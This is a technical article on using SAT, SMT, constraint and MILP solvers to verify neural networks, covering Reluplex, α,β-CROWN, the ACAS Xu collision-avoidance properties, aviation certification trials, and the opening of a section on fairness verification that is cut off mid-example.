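# Logical specifications and automated reasoning for trustworthy, private and explainable machine learning

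## Solvers, specifications and what can be proved about a model

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw logical conclusions. Its main tools are solvers, programs that take a mathematical formula and decide whether any values of its variables make it true. Engineers use them to find errors in chips and software, and to plan and schedule work. Researchers have also applied them to machine learning. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, for example, published a method for verifying neural networks in 2010. A trained model is a fixed mathematical function. If someone can write that function as constraints, they can use a solver to answer questions about the model's behavior on every input in a region, including untested ones.

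A specification states precisely what a model must do, usually as a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs.

### Four kinds of solver

Ganesh, Seshia and Jha (2023), in *Machine learning and logic*, define a SAT solver's task as determining whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies the formula. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". For example, in (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b), the last clause forces b to be false, the first then forces a to be true, and the middle one fails. No assignment works, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the last clause, setting b to true would satisfy it.

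An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver adds theories such as arithmetic, so that formulas can include numbers. *Logic-Enabled Learning, Verification & Explanation of ML Models*, a conference tutorial by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues (2021), includes a scheduling problem with constraints of the form "t₁ ≥ t₂ + 3 or t₂ ≥ t₁ + 2". Here t₁ and t₂ are the starting times of two jobs that share a machine, and one job must finish before the other starts. SMT solvers can express more than SAT solvers but can be far slower.

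Constraint programming (CP) represents a problem as variables with finite lists of possible values and constraints on how those values may combine. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes the method as search interleaved with propagation, which removes values that can no longer occur. Suppose x and y can each be 1 or 2, z can be 1, 2 or 3, and all three must differ. Because x and y must use both 1 and 2, propagation leaves z = 3 before any search begins. "All different" is a global constraint, which is a ready-made pattern. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) notes that solvers have dedicated propagation algorithms for global constraints.

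A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For example, it might maximise 3x + 2y subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 5, where neither variable is negative and x is a whole number. If x could be fractional, the best value would be 7.5, at x = 2.5 and y = 0. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases, x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3. The second case violates the constraint, so the optimum comes from the first and is 6⅔, at x = 2 and y = ⅓.

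The families overlap enough that one problem can often go to several of them. In *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models to CP/SMT/ILP/PB/SAT solvers with CPMpy*, Guns, Bleukx and colleagues (2026) present a library that rewrites a single problem description for each type of solver. For a rewriting to be correct, they require every solution of the new problem to correspond to a solution of the original, and vice versa. This matters for machine learning too, because a solver's proof covers only the constraints it receives and doesn't apply to the model if those constraints misstate it.

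### Hard in theory, often solvable in practice

SAT is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. SMT and CP include SAT as a special case, and MILP is no easier. These worst-case results concern the hardest formulas of a given size, and the formulas that people give to solvers are often much easier.

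In the early 1990s, SAT solvers could handle a few hundred variables, and in some problems they can now handle millions. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a hundred agents on a game map of 1,039 points had to reach their goals without colliding, in as few time steps as possible. The formula for a 24-step plan had 2,832,875 variables, and the solver proved that no such plan exists. The formula for 25 steps had 2,946,190 variables, and the solver found a plan. The whole run, including the attempts at shorter plans, took about 17 seconds.

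Other solver families have a similar record. By the end of the 1990s, according to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers routinely solved real MILP problems with thousands of variables to proven optimality. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* estimates that solvers became about 1,000 times faster on average over the following two decades, with a factor of 20 from faster hardware and 50 from better algorithms, though the gains varied greatly between problems. In the 2025 SMT competition, the solver cvc5 settled 952 of 1,040 benchmarks about fixed-width binary numbers within 20 minutes each, according to SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025). For 727 of them the answer was "no solution", which amounts to a proof. In industry, Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports more than a billion solver calls a day at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon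 Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* more recently put the volume at billions of queries.

Some instances are still hard for solvers. Whalen adds that some of Amazon's larger queries, about code and hardware, are at the limit of what solvers can do. More computing power helps less than one might hope. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the best sequential solver at the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 inputs, with up to 5,000 seconds for each. KIT's own solver, Mallob, solved 301 on 800 cores, with up to 200 seconds for each.

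Much of the success of SAT solvers comes from conflict-driven clause learning, which Ganesh and colleagues explain step by step. The solver first draws every forced conclusion, as with b and a in the example above. When nothing more is forced, it guesses a variable's value and again draws the forced conclusions. If a clause then fails, the solver traces the failure back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. It then undoes those guesses and continues. One added clause can rule out exponentially many assignments that would have failed for the same reason, so the solver never visits most of the search space.

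Why this works so well on industrial formulas is still not understood. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that formulas whose variables fall into loosely connected clusters can be as hard as any, which undermined a popular explanation. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, offer a newer one, based on formulas that split into a sequence of chunks, where a short summary of what the earlier chunks imply is enough to deal with the next. They prove that such formulas have short proofs, and that certain formulas from the verification of arithmetic circuits have this structure. They also say that the field still lacks a rigorous characterisation of which real formulas are tractable. Success on circuits and software is therefore encouraging for machine learning, but it does not guarantee that solvers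 will do as well on formulas from neural networks, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Asking for a counterexample

Ganesh and colleagues describe formal verification as having three inputs: a system, an environment in which it operates, and a property. The output is yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, and some tools back up a yes with a certificate that a separate program can check. When the system is a machine learning model, the environment is the set of allowed inputs and the property is the condition on the outputs.

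A solver can check whether a model meets a specification by searching for a counterexample. The user translates the model into constraints, adds the input condition and the *negation* of the desired output condition, and asks the solver for a solution. Any solution is an allowed input for which the model's output violates the desired condition. If the constraints have no solution, the property holds for every allowed input.

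A very small network shows how this goes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and one neuron with output y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and is the commonest non-linear step in the networks that solvers handle. Let the specification be that y never exceeds 1 as long as x₁ is at most 0.5. The query is then:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), y > 1

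No counterexample exists, because 2x₁ is at most 1 and subtracting x₂ cannot raise it. The specification therefore holds for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. Under the tighter specification y ≤ 0.98, the solver returns a counterexample such as x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0, where y = 1.

Testing would probably have missed this violation. Only one allowed input in 5,000 violates the tighter limit, so a tester who draws 1,000 of them at random has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure. More samples reduce the risk but don't remove it, and in a network with thousands of inputs the share of violating inputs can be many orders of magnitude smaller. Testing does, however, run on models of any size. Bardin, Jha and Ganesh note in *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning* that testing methods for neural networks often scale better than verification but give no guarantees.

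The same query works for models other than neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues consider a classifier with two rules over features that take the values 0, 1 or 2. One rule predicts "plus" if 2x₁ + x₂ > 0, and the other predicts "minus" if 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. To check whether both rules can fire on the same input, the user queries an SMT solver for a point that satisfies both conditions. One such point is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where the rules contradict each other.

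### Sound and complete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says that, for safety, the most important way to classify verifiers is by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it is always right when it answers "the property holds". Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answered "don't know" to every question would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no.

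Practical tools that give up completeness do so for speed. Many of them compute a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer, and ignore how the neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a tool that treats the neurons separately can only place it between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. The tool is still sound, because its limits always contain the true output.

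Methods that claim to be both sound and complete usually rely on SMT or MILP, and their long running times come from the ReLUs. A ReLU outputs 0 if its input z is negative and z otherwise. If the allowed network inputs leave both cases possible, the neuron is called unstable, and the solver may have to consider each case. Twenty unstable neurons allow about a million combinations. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the complexity of MIPVerify, a well-known MILP-based verifier, as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs. If a complete verifier runs out of time, the user learns no more than they would from an incomplete one.

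### Turning goals into formal questions

"Reliable", "fair", "private" and "explainable" are ordinary words, and a solver needs formulas. For reliability the usual formula is a condition on outputs, and the one that researchers have studied most is local robustness: no change to a given input within a stated small size alters the predicted class. Write f(x)ⱼ for the score that the model gives class j on input x, c for the class of x, and ε for the largest change allowed in any one feature. The model is locally robust at x if

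for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: argmaxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = c

where "argmax" picks out the class with the highest score. If x is a photograph, the features are pixel values, and the formula covers every picture that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. MIPVerify takes the network, x, c and ε, and either confirms robustness or returns an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network puts in another class. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) casts the question as an optimisation problem, in which the network is robust exactly when the optimal value is below zero. The word "local" deserves attention. A proof at one photograph covers its close neighbours and implies nothing about the next photograph.

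Fairness and privacy call for relational properties, which compare two runs of a model, or two models. This is because no single output is unfair or breaches privacy on its own. A simple fairness condition is that two applicants who differ only in sex receive the same decision. To check it, the user gives the solver two copies of the model, requires the two inputs to agree on everything except sex, and asks for different outputs. Any solution is a pair of applicants whom the model treats differently only because of their sex. Monotonicity, for instance that a higher income never lowers a credit score, is also a relational property. Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy, compares two runs of a computation on datasets that differ in one person's record. It limits how much that record can change the probability of any output. Because it involves probabilities, it is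 harder for solvers to check than whether two decisions match.

A solver can explain a prediction by finding a sufficient set of features, meaning one whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a small logical example. A model outputs "yes" when x₁ and x₂ are both true, or when x₁ and x₃ are, and all three are true in the input being explained. If x₁ and x₂ are fixed and x₃ is left free, the solver cannot find a "no", so those two features are sufficient. Both are needed, because the solver can find a "no" with only x₁ fixed, by making x₂ and x₃ false, or with only x₂ fixed, by making x₁ false. Logicians call a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed a prime implicant.

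### Where the programme comes from

In July 2022, Sébastien Bardin, Somesh Jha and Vijay Ganesh brought researchers from machine learning and logic together for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Their report describes two fields that had developed in parallel with little contact. Methods that scale well for ordinary software did not seem to scale for neural networks. Reluplex, an SMT solver designed for networks of ReLUs, could analyse only a few thousand nodes. For Bardin and colleagues, the "pressing question" was how to reach networks with millions. They also asked which logic should express a model's properties, and how complete verification compares with testing, which takes less computation.

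Ganesh, Jha and Sanjit Seshia wrote in a 2023 paper that logical specification languages and SAT, SMT, CP and MILP solvers would "likely play an important role" in making machine learning trustworthy, private and explainable. But the paper is mostly about learning inside solvers, program synthesis, and networks that receive corrections from a solver. They surveyed little of the work on verifying trained models because it was "still quite new", and they thought it too early to tell which approaches would dominate. They referred readers instead to VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of neural network verifiers, and VNN-LIB, the standard language for the verifiers' queries.

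Speakers at Dagstuhl had already presented several of the rival approaches. Rajeev Alur presented a safety proof for the neural network that steers a model racing car. Hazem Torfah used solvers to build simple interpretations of opaque classifiers, Matt Fredrikson put an SMT solver inside a network as one of its layers, and Ravi Mangal spoke on the need for run-time techniques. Researchers who have built on such work differ in where they apply the solver. Some want to prove that the trained model is correct, fair or private. Others attach guarantees to explanations of single predictions, or learn models small enough for a person to read. Still others build the rules into training, or leave the model unchanged and check its outputs. Critics doubt that any of these kinds of proof can provide much assurance about general AI systems.

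Researchers disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone can specify the right property. For automated driving, Chih-Hong Cheng told the seminar, the real challenge is to specify the conditions in which the car will operate. The second is how large a model verification needs to handle. In response to the call for millions of nodes, Tacchella pointed to applications in which small models already perform to industry standards. The third is whether to trust the proofs, since *No Soundness in the Real World* warns that the solvers behind them may contain heuristics that break soundness.

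## The case for proving trained networks correct

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, Huan Zhang, Taylor Johnson and many other verification researchers hold that a neural network in a safety-critical role needs a proof that covers every allowed input, and that solvers can supply one. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argue in *Reluplex* (2017) that such simulations are not enough once neural networks choose the manoeuvres, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points.

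The usual checks on aircraft software do not help with neural networks. For conventional code, engineers measure how much of the program their tests exercise, and they trace each part of it back to a requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darren Cofer (2023) of Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, explains that tests of a network easily reach 100 per cent coverage without revealing unintended behaviour, and that no single weight or neuron represents a design choice that someone could trace to a requirement.

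### A network small enough to check by hand

The methods are easiest to follow on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2.

The method that needs the least computation finds limits for each neuron separately. The inputs to the two ReLUs, z₁ and z₂, both lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That limit is sound but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0, and h₂ only when x₂ = 1.

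A tighter method keeps track of x₂. Linear constraints cannot express the bend in a ReLU, but they can enclose it in a triangle. For z between −1 and 1, the triangle is h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 1)/2, where the upper limit is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends. If z lies between l and u instead, the line is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Adding the upper lines for both neurons gives

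y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel, which is where the improvement comes from, but 1.5 is still above 1.2. To finish the proof, the verifier splits on the signs of z₁ and z₂:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which is at most 1.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim holds. When z₁ ≤ 0, the verifier does not need to split on z₂, because the crude limit on h₂ is enough to prove that y ≤ 1. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier splits a problem into cases and discards each case where the computed limits already prove the claim. Verifying a network with many unstable neurons depends heavily on discarding cases early, before they have to be split further.

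### Handing the whole network to a general solver

A MILP solver can take the whole question at once. For h₁, the user adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ a, h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 − a

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h₁ ≤ z₁, which together with h₁ ≥ z₁ forces h₁ = z₁. If a = 0, the constraints h₁ ≤ a and h₁ ≥ 0 force h₁ = 0. The variable a therefore records which side of the bend the neuron is on. The user encodes h₂ in the same way, with its own binary variable, and asks the solver to maximise y.

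The solver first lets a take fractional values. Adding the two upper limits on h₁ then gives 2h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle, so the solver's first answer is 1.5. It then reaches the true maximum of 1 by splitting on the binary variables, much as in the proof by hand.

The encoding depends on knowing that z₁ lies between −1 and 1. A user without such limits must use a very large constant M, which makes the upper limits h₁ ≤ Ma and h₁ ≤ z₁ + M(1 − a). Katz and colleagues did this when they tried the MILP solver Gurobi on networks. With M = 1,000, h₁ can be as high as 500.5 when a is allowed to be fractional, so the relaxation is too loose to be useful until the solver finds better limits.

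To use an SMT solver, the user writes each ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, otherwise h = 0". The SAT part picks a case for each neuron, and the arithmetic part checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. In the worst case, the solver has to check every combination of cases.

No encoding can avoid this worst case entirely unless SAT can be solved quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by turning SAT formulas into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so one ReLU is enough to compute a clause. A network that adds up the values of a formula's n clauses outputs n exactly when the formula is true, so a method that could quickly verify any ReLU network could also quickly solve SAT.

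A SAT solver can handle a network without any arithmetic if the network is binarised, meaning that its weights and the outputs of its neurons are all +1 or −1. Such a neuron counts votes. Suppose it has weights +1, +1 and −1, and outputs +1 when the weighted sum is positive. This happens exactly when at least two of these statements are true: the first input is +1 (p), the second is +1 (q), the third is −1 (r). If o means that the output is +1, six clauses express the neuron exactly:

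(not o or p or q), (not o or p or r), (not o or q or r),
(o or not p or not q), (o or not p or not r), (o or not q or not r)

For neurons with hundreds of inputs this list would be far too long, so encoders add variables that keep a running count.

Binarising a network can reduce its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three binarised networks that recognise German traffic signs. The one with only binary parameters was 81.5 per cent accurate. The two that also had some real-valued parameters were about 95 and 96 per cent accurate, although they also used larger images.

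### Reluplex and lazy case splitting

Katz and colleagues compared their purpose-built solver, Reluplex, with general solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Of the general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were those where it could avoid splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find inputs that satisfy a query, but not how well they prove that none exist.

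Reluplex extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programming (LP), which is MILP without the whole-number variables. Simplex starts from values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and lets them temporarily violate h = max(0, z). It fixes these violations in the same way.

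On the small network, the solver looks for an input with y above 1.2. A run might start with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.3, which gives y = 1.3, while x₁ and x₂ are still 0. Because z₁ is 0 and does not match h₁, the solver raises x₁ to 1. That repairs the first neuron but leaves z₂ = 0, which does not match h₂ = 0.3. Raising x₂ to 0.3 repairs the second neuron but lowers z₁ to 0.7, so h₁ is wrong again. If the solver lowers h₁ to 0.7, y falls to 1, which is too small. The solver can keep making repairs without ever fixing everything at once, because no input gives y above 1.2.

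After five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits it into its two cases. This lazy case splitting saves work because most ReLUs in a larger network never need that many repairs. The solver also keeps computing tighter limits. If they show that some z is always positive or always negative, that ReLU becomes linear and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs eliminated all the rest. When limits contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split responsible. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it undoes the later ones at once.

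### Bound propagation on graphics processors

Reluplex relies on simplex, and many later verifiers solved a linear program for every case. The current leading approach replaces most of that linear programming with much faster calculations. Its best-known tool is α,β-CROWN, named after three methods that build on one another.

CROWN uses the same method as the hand calculation that gave 1.5. It starts from the output and replaces each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight. It then substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear expression such as x₁ + 0.5, whose maximum over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. The steps are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run them for many cases at once.

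For a ReLU with input z and output h, the lower bound h ≥ αz holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method that trains networks, to make the limits as tight as possible. Every allowed slope gives a valid limit, so the tool can stop at any time without losing soundness.

In branch and bound, CROWN cannot make full use of the constraint that defines the current case. Suppose the verifier is in the case z₂ ≤ 0, which means x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and needs an upper limit on x₁ + x₂. Bound propagation uses only the input box and returns 2. β-CROWN adds a term β(1 − x₁ − x₂) to the expression. For any β ≥ 0, this term is never negative in this case, so the sum is still an upper limit on x₁ + x₂. With β = 1, the inputs cancel and the limit is 1, which is exact. The tool also uses gradient ascent to find good values of β.

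Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, proved that this method is sound and complete when branch and bound splits on the ReLUs. Without β, it would be incomplete, because plain bound propagation cannot recognise when a case contains no inputs. They also showed that, with the best α and β, the method gives the same bound as an LP solver using the same bounds on the hidden neurons. It can do better than the usual LP methods because it can also tighten the hidden-neuron bounds, which those methods keep fixed.

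Experiments on one small image classifier show why the field moved away from general solvers. Each verifier had an hour to check each of 100 properties. An LP-based verifier took 2,368 seconds and explored about 1,000 cases per property on average, and it ran out of time on 36 per cent of the properties. A MILP-based verifier ran out of time on 68 per cent. β-CROWN took 118 seconds and explored about 208,000 cases per property on average, and it ran out of time on 3 per cent. The LP-based verifier spent more than two seconds on each case, while β-CROWN spent less than a thousandth of a second. Part of the difference is hardware, since the older tools ran on ordinary processors. But LP solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU, so how much a verifier can benefit from that hardware depends on its algorithm.

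General solvers are still used, but in a smaller role. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP encoding, after bound propagation has found tight limits for the constants, which addresses the problem with the large M. For some small networks, Wang and colleagues used 80 per cent of the time budget to compute the hidden neurons' limits with MILP before starting branch and bound, and found that worthwhile.

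Developers are still finding ways to explore fewer cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. It more than halved the running time on proofs that a neural network controller keeps a system stable.

### Learning from failed cases

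Clause learning, in which a solver records why a case failed, is a large part of SAT solvers' success, but branch and bound keeps no such record. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex lost much of this benefit by moving the case splits from the SAT part of the solver into the arithmetic part. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, moves the splits back. It gives each neuron a true/false variable that is true when the neuron is active (z > 0), and a SAT-style search assigns the values. After each assignment, an LP solver and bound propagation check whether a counterexample is still possible.

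On the small network, let v₁ and v₂ be the variables for the two neurons. The search could go as follows:

1. With nothing assigned, bound propagation gives y ≤ 1.5, so a counterexample is still possible.
2. NeuralSAT guesses that v₁ is false. Now y is at most 1, which contradicts y > 1.2. It learns the clause (v₁), undoes the guess and sets v₁ to true.
3. The limit is still 1.5, so it guesses that v₂ is false. Again y is at most 1, and it learns (v₂).
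4. Both variables are now true, and y = 2x₁ − 1 is at most 1. No guess is left to undo, so no counterexample exists.

Clause learning saves no work in this example, because the search visits the same cases as the proof by hand. It helps in larger networks. If the solver learns (v₂ or v₃) in one part of the search, it can set neuron 3 to active wherever it later makes neuron 2 inactive, without trying the alternative. NeuralSAT also restarts the search periodically, for instance after 300 cases, and tries the neurons in a different order. It keeps the learned clauses because they are facts about the network and hold in any order. On one hard benchmark, Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53 per cent more problems.

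That is good evidence that SAT techniques also work on networks, though it does not show that a verifier needs them. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers in the 2026 competition combined GPU bound propagation with branch and bound.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The original design looked up these advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), and has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

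A network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3, for instance, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input conditions are a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (nearly head-on), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex searched for an input that violates the property.

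| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours, all networks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 |
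| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 | 11 |
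| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 |

Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. They occurred because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

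Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points of one network. The time grew steeply with the size of the region around each point. For one of the points, a proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 (on the network's own scale) and 4 hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

The ACAS Xu properties have since become a standard benchmark. Later work checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, bringing the total to 186 checks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each check, a limit the organisers chose so that the whole set would fit into six hours. A tool may still fail to finish in time, but expectations have changed greatly since 2017. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, is now covered in a MathWorks tutorial for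 engineers, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

The tutorial splits the ranges of the inputs instead of the signs of the neurons, which suits a network with only five inputs. In the small network, restricting x₁ to at most 0.5 makes the triangles narrower, and they give y ≤ 0.67. They give y ≤ 0.9 for x₁ between 0.5 and 0.75, and y ≤ 1.2 for x₁ between 0.75 and 1. Together, these bounds prove the claim without deciding the sign of any neuron. With thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, there would be far too many ranges to split.

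Each proof concerns a single piece of advice, and none shows that an aircraft following a series of them will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that studied the lookup table and identified regions where no collision can occur. Checking single responses can still expose dangerous behaviour. Cofer reports that he and two colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check a different collision avoidance network, from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

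### A regulator's trial

Regulators have begun to examine the method. In April 2023 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Collins Aerospace published a joint study called ForMuLA, short for "Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance". Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that a machine learning component was developed properly and behaves as intended.

The study's test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. These estimates help ground crews replace a part when its condition requires it, instead of on a fixed schedule. The network takes a window of successive readings from several sensors and outputs a single number. Collins also contributed three such networks to the verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe their properties.

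A robustness property starts from a real set of readings and lets 2 to 16 of them vary by 5 to 40 per cent. The estimate of remaining life must then stay within a set distance of the original estimate. Someone has to decide how large an error is tolerable, which isn't necessary for a classifier because only a change of class counts as a failure.

A monotonicity property requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when readings shift one way by between 5 and 20 per cent. For example, a stronger sign of wear should never lengthen the estimated life. These properties start from a fixed point where the estimate is already known, so the query needs only one copy of the network instead of the usual two, but each proof holds only around that point. The benchmark also includes "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in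 given ranges.

EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to assess a model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended, for a set of the agency's key certification objectives. It also said that the tools need further development before they can handle a wider range of machine learning applications, and that networks with many inputs need more research. It did not recommend any particular tool. The result is encouraging for verification researchers, but the stakes in the trial were low, because the estimates are used for maintenance on the ground and an error would not directly endanger a flight.

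In August 2023, ISO/IEC (2023) published standard 24029-2, which covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. EASA passed ForMuLA's findings to MLEAP, a larger research project on approving machine learning. EASA says MLEAP's final report will support the agency's rulemaking on AI and its work on industry standards.

In 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues that takes a broader approach. Its example is a system that helps an aircraft align with a runway. The report builds on the "Overarching Properties", which require that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A solver's proof could help show that the system carries out the intended behaviour, but it cannot show that this behaviour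 is the right one.

Cofer's own proposal for certification gives proof a limited role. For functions whose failure would have minor effects, he would accept ordinary testing with some extra information about the training data and operating conditions. A network in a more critical role, even one whose failure could be catastrophic, could qualify if it has a few well-defined sensor inputs. The developer would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. He thinks complex networks, such as those that interpret camera images, cannot yet meet this standard.

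Cofer also points out that the most useful neural networks in aviation are the hardest to verify. Those that are easiest to verify, such as the networks for ACAS Xu, do jobs that other software can already do, and their main advantage is saving memory or computing time. Neural networks offer the most in interpreting images, but image networks are hard to verify because they are large and because it is difficult to say exactly what they should do.

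## The case for proving fairness and privacy

Models that make decisions about people are often easier to verify than the image networks that worry Cofer. A credit or hiring model may take only a dozen or so inputs, such as age, income and years of work. The fairness question is whether the outcome would change if one person's sex were different, and the privacy question is whether it would change if one person's record were missing from the training data. Neither requires anyone to state the right decision for each applicant. Sumon Biswas, Hridesh Rajan, Dana Drachsler-Cohen and others hold that a solver can answer such questions by comparing two runs.

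### One applicant, two copies of the model

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, call a model M individually fair if no two possible inputs x and x′ meet all three of these conditions:

- xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every unprotected feature i
- xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ for at least one protected feature j, such as race, sex or age
- M(x) ≠ M(x′)

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, illustrate the idea with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, sex x₂ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It computes

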